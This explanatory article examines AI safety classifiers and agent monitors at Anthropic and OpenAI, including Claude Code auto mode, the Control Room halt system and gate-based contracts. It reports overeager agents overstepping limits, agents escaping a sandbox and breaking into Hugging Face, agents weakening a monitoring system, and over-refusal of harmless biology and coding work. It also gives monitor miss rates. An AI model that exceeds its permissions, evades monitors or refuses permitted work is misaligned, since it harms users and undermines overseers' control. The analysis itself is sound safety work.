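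Anthropic says the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper. Compared with the older design as rebuilt for the new tests, the rate fell by about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

Cunningham and colleagues don't state what share of harmful requests the final version stops. They report that about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack exchanges succeeded against a probe used alone and set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Because the exchanges were recorded, the attackers couldn't adapt to the probe, so the miss rate against a determined person is probably higher.

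### OpenAI's filters

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also uses staged checks. Cunningham and colleagues report that a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation concerns biology, and only those conversations go on to a second check that takes more computing power. This topic filter has a simpler task than Anthropic's probe, but it also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage. Nerdschalk, a technology website, reports that a monitor for two of OpenAI's 2025 models blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in tests. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 95% because the tests used different prompts.

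In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that take a written policy as input and reason about whether content breaks it. A developer can change the policy by editing its text, without generating new examples or training a new classifier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that OpenAI uses a similar internal tool to update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches new models with strict policies that it adjusts later.

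OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that this flexible approach can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that reasoning about each item can take a lot of time and computation. The approach therefore seems best suited to rules that change often, or to the second stage of a cascade.

On a public set of moderation examples, both models had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful items caught and the share of flags that are right. The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common harmful content is, so the same models could score lower where it is rarer.

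### When almost every conversation is harmless

Imagine a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, close to the 2025 figures, produces 95 correct flags and about 4,000 wrong ones. Only 2.3% of its roughly 4,100 flags are right. In general, if π is the share of conversations that are harmful, *s* the share of those caught and *f* the false alarm rate, then

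$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

| False alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 95 | 4,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise the first result only to 2.4%. Reducing false alarms helps far more.

The same calculation shows why an F1 score is a poor guide to how a filter will perform on live traffic. Suppose 30% of the items in a test set are harmful, and a filter catches 83% of them, with 83% of its flags correct. It then wrongly flags about 7% of the harmless items. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 73,000 of the million conversations, and only about one flag in 900 would be right.

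Automatic blocking can still make sense even when so few flags are correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, one harmless conversation in 250 gets an unnecessary refusal, which may be acceptable if the classifier also stops 95 dangerous ones. But a flag is very weak evidence against the person who triggered it. If the company closed an account after every flag, it would punish about 42 innocent users for each guilty one.

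Human reviewers can't approve each flagged reply while the user waits, so they have to review the flags afterwards. At five minutes each, 4,100 flags would take about 340 hours. Nearly everything the reviewers saw would be harmless, and they could easily become as inattentive as the operator in Tempe. They would also never see the five harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

It would be better to block exchanges at a low score and send human reviewers only the highest-scoring ones, or accounts with several flags. Repeated flags would still pick out experts along with attackers, because false alarms aren't independent. A toxicologist, for example, asks about poisons every day. If false alarms were independent, a harmless user with 20 conversations would collect three or more flags only about once in 14,000 cases.

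### Who gets the wrongful refusals

A low average rate of wrongful refusals can hide a much higher rate for a few users. If a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of all conversations, and all of those refusals fall on the 1% that concern chemistry, then one in 20 chemistry conversations is wrongly refused. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false alarms more noticeably for chemistry questions.

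Complaints show a similar pattern. In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, filed over 30 reports that the classifiers had blocked harmless work, according to SC Media. They said the classifiers had flagged ordinary software development, structural biology and cybersecurity teaching materials. Thirty reports are few for a widely used product, but most people who get a needless refusal probably don't report it.

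Anthropic launched Fable 5 with much more cautious safeguards, which blocked almost all biology queries. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company wanted to release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the firm Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that the safeguards intervened on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions.

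When a classifier flags an exchange with Fable 5, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to carry out the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The arrangement resembles Simplex, with a less capable model as the fallback. The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, so Anthropic can use a larger margin. This design also depends on the weaker model being safe to use for the requests that look most dangerous.

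In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts, described the permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic says it still generally catches harmful content but gives no miss rate. If few harmful requests now get through, most of the original margin was needed because the classifier was imprecise rather than because the questions were dangerous.

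Better classifiers won't remove the remaining conflict. A vaccine developer and someone planning an attack may both need to know how to grow the same pathogen, and they could ask in identical words. A score based on the text can't distinguish the two requests, just as the care robot's range sensor can't detect whether a resident has invited the robot closer. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

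Anthropic is responding by developing "trusted access" for verified researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes two releases of one model with different levels of safeguards. Trusted access moves the decision from the classifier to whoever approves applicants, and students and independent researchers may find it hard to qualify.

People also need to know when a safeguard has affected their answer, so that they can rephrase the question, use another tool or report a mistake. Without a notice, they may conclude that the model is bad at the task, and the developer loses a chance to learn about the false alarm. One of Fable 5's safeguards, which applied to work on developing advanced language models, was initially invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after complaints and made it visible, while warning that false alarms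 might increase as it refined the classifiers.

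## Monitors that can stop AI agents

A chatbot's classifier only has to check text. AI agents also run commands, change files and use people's accounts, and whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user asked for. Deleting a folder is routine if the user named that folder, but it can do serious harm if the agent guessed that nobody needed it. The command is identical in both cases, so a watchdog that checks only the command cannot tell them apart.

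### From proposal to decision

An agent works in a loop. It proposes an action, receives the result and uses that to choose the next action. A watchdog component can check each action before it runs:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command that deletes old files.
2. Fixed rules decide the easy cases. Reading a file changes nothing, for example, so it usually needs no further check.
3. A classifier judges the remaining actions against a written policy and the user's request.
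4. The system allows the action, blocks it so that the agent has to find another way, asks a person, or halts the session.

A monitor can also review actions after they have run. This doesn't slow the agent down, but it can only prevent further harm.

Designers can't measure how close a command is to harming someone, so they have to create a margin in some other way, such as by limiting permissions. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* explains that its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits file and network access. Codex must request approval to act outside the sandbox, and a second AI agent can give that approval in place of the user. OpenAI found that this reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests in a sample from March 2026. If those approvals were right, nearly all the actions Codex asked to take outside the sandbox were harmless, so the sandbox leaves a margin between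 what Codex can do without approval and what would cause harm.

Spending limits need a margin when information arrives late. Suppose a user lets an agent spend €100, and each order takes a minute to appear in the account. If the agent can place a €10 order every 20 seconds, three orders may be missing from the total, so the watchdog must stop the agent when the account shows €70. A time limit can also be a margin, as in CSIRO's five-minute watchdog.

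Designers can also apply a stricter rule to actions that nobody can undo. A programmer can reverse an edit if the project keeps its earlier versions, but can't take back a password that an agent has posted online.

### Claude Code's automatic approvals

Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention. Users could otherwise switch off all the permission prompts. Auto mode, which Anthropic added in 2026, gives the decision to a classifier instead.

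The main target is an agent that tries to help but goes further than the user wanted. In one case from Anthropic's records, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode allows tools that only read or search, and edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and reverse those edits. It suspends any broad permission that would let the agent run arbitrary code unchecked. The classifier, a Claude model with written instructions, checks the remaining actions, including shell commands and web requests.

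The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A separate detector scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

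If an agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, a classifier that doesn't see the agent's explanations and results can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. But the classifier missed more overeager actions when Anthropic included that information. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

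The classifier has two stages, like the cascade that screens Claude's chats. A quick yes-or-no check leans towards blocking, and a slower check reasons about the actions the first one flags. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

| | False alarms in ordinary work | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
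|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 810 of 850 false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is nine of the 52, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 17% may also be optimistic, because the 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out actions that nobody noticed.

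In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The care robot's designers faced the same difficulty with "uninvited". Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its drawbacks.

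### What happens after a refusal

When auto mode refuses an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the program.

If every false alarm ended the session, even a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action would give a 500-action task an 87% chance of ending early. But letting the agent continue after an alarm gives it more chances to do harm. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the agent would have a 43% chance of succeeding within three attempts. The real figure is probably lower, since similar actions tend to get similar verdicts.

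Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that rate. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of only 26 actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal even if the agent never does anything wrong.

### Compared with asking the user

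In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

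Auto mode allowed only six of the commands that testers rejected, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. That is very little added protection for all the extra prompts. The testers also got worse as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The safety operator in Tempe had a similar problem.

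The comparison probably makes auto mode look better than it is. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and a developer guarding a real customer database has more reason to read carefully. The command was also clearly dangerous, so the comparison did not test judgments about consent, which caused most of the misses in the earlier test. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

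But few people seem to check that carefully. By mid-2026, users were approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. This fits the experiment, but people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

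Tests by other organisations had mixed results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, attempted 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts had succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so the test provides almost no evidence about the watchdog.

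BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the least favourable result, from researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich who wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Of 142 actions that should have been blocked, auto mode let through 115, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions. Some of the misses may be actions that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. A Claude model labelled most actions as right or wrong, with some human checking, and another judge might have read the ambiguous requests differently. The 81% miss rate is so far from the 11% in Anthropic's experiment that neither is a general rate. Auto mode seems good at stopping commands that are dangerous whoever asked for them, but much weaker at judging actions whose acceptability depends on what a vague request meant.

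Anthropic has since made some rules absolute. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request, so users who want this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. OpenAI's reviewer is more flexible and, according to OpenAI, can approve a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorisation. Claw Times reports that it caught 90.3% of overeager actions in tests on artificial cases. An absolute rule will block some legitimate work, but it removes the need to judge whether the user has consented, which is the hardest judgment for these classifiers.

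### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents that its staff use, with checks that took place after the agents had acted. By March 2026, the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months, according to IT Brief Australia. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. OpenAI's deliberate tests caused many of the moderate alerts. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but this is weak evidence that it misses few incidents, because employees can only report what they notice.

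Checking actions one at a time became less effective as agents began to work for hours or days. Copying a customer list into a temporary file may be fine, and so may uploading a temporary file, but doing both can leak data. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company suspended internal access to a long-running model after it took unwanted actions that the company had not anticipated in its tests. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. The user can examine what happened and resume the work if it was a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It did not report rates for missed actions or false alarms.

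By October 2026 this had become a four-layer system, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes. Probes of the model's internal activity do the first screening, an AI reviewer reads what they flag, and an investigating agent examines the most suspicious cases. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass, which is a good way to estimate the probes' miss rate. If the reviewer finds ten problems in the sample, about 200 probably got past the probes. However, internal coding sessions skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so the sample doesn't measure what the reviewer misses in those sessions.

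This monitoring takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Anthropic's latest chatbot classifiers add about 1%.

Monitored systems can also affect the monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two agents did so in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models are harder to monitor. Sha's condition for Simplex is that faults in the complex part must not corrupt the part that supervises it. This condition is therefore even more important for agents that can edit software.

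### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection meant to prevent harm even if one fails. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It has also built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

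*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job needs an identification number from Control Room. The job sends this number with each request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a halt order, Control Room answers "no". However, the software stores recent answers to cope with the volume of requests, so it can keep using an old "yes" for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

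OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models rather than in the code for individual jobs, which researchers write and constantly change. A faulty job therefore can't prevent its own halt. But the halt order cuts off only the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of the job may keep running, so a command the agent has already started could still finish. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many halts were false alarms.

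### What 35 seconds permits

An agent that performs *r* actions per second can perform up to *r* × *d* more actions during a delay of *d* seconds. The table gives this maximum for the 35-second delay and two longer ones.

| Rate of action | 35 seconds | 1 hour and 35 seconds | 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one action every 5 seconds | 7 | 727 | 1,800 |
| One agent, two actions per second | 70 | 7,270 | 18,000 |
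| 100 agents, each acting every 5 seconds | 700 | 72,700 | 180,000 |

Suppose an agent must not delete more than 100 records, it can delete two per second, and a halt order can take up to 35 seconds to work. The agent may delete 70 more records after the order is sent, so the watchdog must send it by the 30th deletion. As with the care robot's stopping distance, slowing down helps. If the designers limit the agent to one deletion every 3.5 seconds, it can delete only ten more records after the order, so the watchdog can wait until the 90th deletion to send it.

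The 35 seconds are usually a small part of the total delay. Under the rules OpenAI published in August 2026, the monitor should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Pausing by default is sensible, but the two steps together can take an hour, about a hundred times as long as the halt.

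Responding within an hour can be fast enough for some dangers. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the recorded activity, and they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

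People can also fail to act on an alert. In September, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited access to the internet. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic stop that OpenAI expected didn't happen, and staff were unsure whether to stop the run. They ended it by hand two and a half hours later, as Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports. That seems well beyond the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rules had allowed since August. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines OpenAI issued soon afterwards, which recommend pausing an affected run automatically.

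A faster halt would not have solved this, because nobody ordered one. Harm that takes less than a second, such as deleting a database, happens too fast for any halt, so only a check before the action can prevent it.

### Separate gates or one score

A watchdog for agents often considers several signals, such as whether an action is permitted, whether its information is current and whether it exposes a secret. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues against adding these into a single risk score, because a good result on one signal can then hide a bad result on another. He proposes "Runtime Assurance Contracts", in which an action must pass a separate gate for each mandatory condition.

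There are six basic gates. The action must be within the agent's authority, its information must be up to date, and the record of evidence must be complete. The component must be suitable for the task, a qualified reviewer must be available in time if the policy requires one, and no earlier failure may remain unresolved. If $g_i$ is the result of gate *i*, the agent may act only if

$$g_1=g_2=\dots=g_6=1$$

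An unknown result counts as a failure. A score-based watchdog instead allows the action if

$$\sum_i w_i m_i<\tau$$

where $m_i$ is the strength of a risk signal, $w_i$ its weight and τ the threshold. Zabolotnii takes an example from a software vendor with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's password scores 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.38, so it passes. Even complete certainty would add only 0.45.

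He compared the two methods on 174 constructed file changes by a coding agent, half of them faulty. The vendor's settings let through 80 of the 87 faulty changes. The gates let through seven at first, and none after he improved the detectors using the same cases. They also refused two of the 87 acceptable changes.

Most of this advantage comes from the vendor's threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the weighted score made the same decisions as the gates. Zabolotnii proves that for yes-or-no signals this happens whenever the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one signal is then enough to block an action. Gates are still easier to get right, since nobody can accidentally choose weights that let one condition make up for another. They also record which condition failed.

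Neither method can respond to a danger that no detector recognises. An AI model from another company wrote 124 further cases without seeing the gates, and both methods let through the same 35 of the 79 faulty changes among them. Some of those were fake passwords or were outside what the detectors were meant to catch. Excluding these, the gates still missed 16 of 62, about a quarter.

Adding scores is reasonable when they measure the same danger, as the probe and the classifier in Anthropic's chatbot safeguard do. A missing permission and an outdated patient record are different problems, so a good score on one doesn't make up for a bad score on the other. But using a separate gate for each problem increases false alarms. If each of six gates wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable actions, and their errors are independent, together they block about 11% of those actions.

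The proposal's most useful addition may be that a person's approval applies to only one version of an action and expires if the action, the rules or the underlying information change. In 18 scenarios that Zabolotnii wrote to test such changes, the full contract gave the intended result every time, while gates without this memory of approvals did so in 12. A rule like this would help with one kind of miss in Claude Code, where the classifier treated approval of a similar action as approval of the current one.

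All of these tests used artificial cases, and Zabolotnii doesn't claim that they establish safety in real use. In a further test with 72 proposed actions, a separately written program with the same information and rules did exactly as well as the contract.

### When stopping does harm

Zabolotnii also warns that stopping by default can cause harm through delayed care, denied service, downtime and unequal access to scarce reviewers. In one of his examples, an agent prepares a medication order. If the patient's list of medicines is out of date, the agent must refresh it, and a qualified clinician must then approve the order. If no clinician is available in time, the agent must wait or stop, and it may never treat silence as approval.

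That rule blocks a dangerous prescription but leaves the patient without medicine. If fewer clinicians work at night, patients who need a drug then will wait longest, even though the same checks apply to everyone. A hospital that counted only blocked bad orders would miss this harm.

Stopping partway can be worse than finishing or never starting. An agent that halts halfway through paying wages leaves half the staff unpaid, and one that halts while moving patient records may leave them split between two systems. Cutting off the model also removes the component that was tracking the remaining steps. Designers can reduce this danger by halting only between complete steps, or by preparing a simple program that reverses an unfinished step. This program is a fallback in the sense of the Simplex architecture and must be ready before the agent starts work.

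How readily a watchdog should stop an agent depends on who is waiting for the result. Control Room refuses every request if it breaks down, which is reasonable for research. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The suspension delayed its research but did not hold up any patient's treatment. If a hospital's medicine-ordering agent were stopped whenever its monitor broke down, a server fault could interrupt treatment across the hospital.

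Interventions short of a full stop make false alarms less harmful. Claude Code's watchdog first blocks a single action, and Zabolotnii's contract can trigger a retry, switch to another component or escalate to a person before it stops anything. He also recommends limiting how long a service may be unavailable and naming a person responsible for the safe fallback. For the medication agent, that would mean deciding in advance which clinician takes over the order and how soon the patient must receive the drug.
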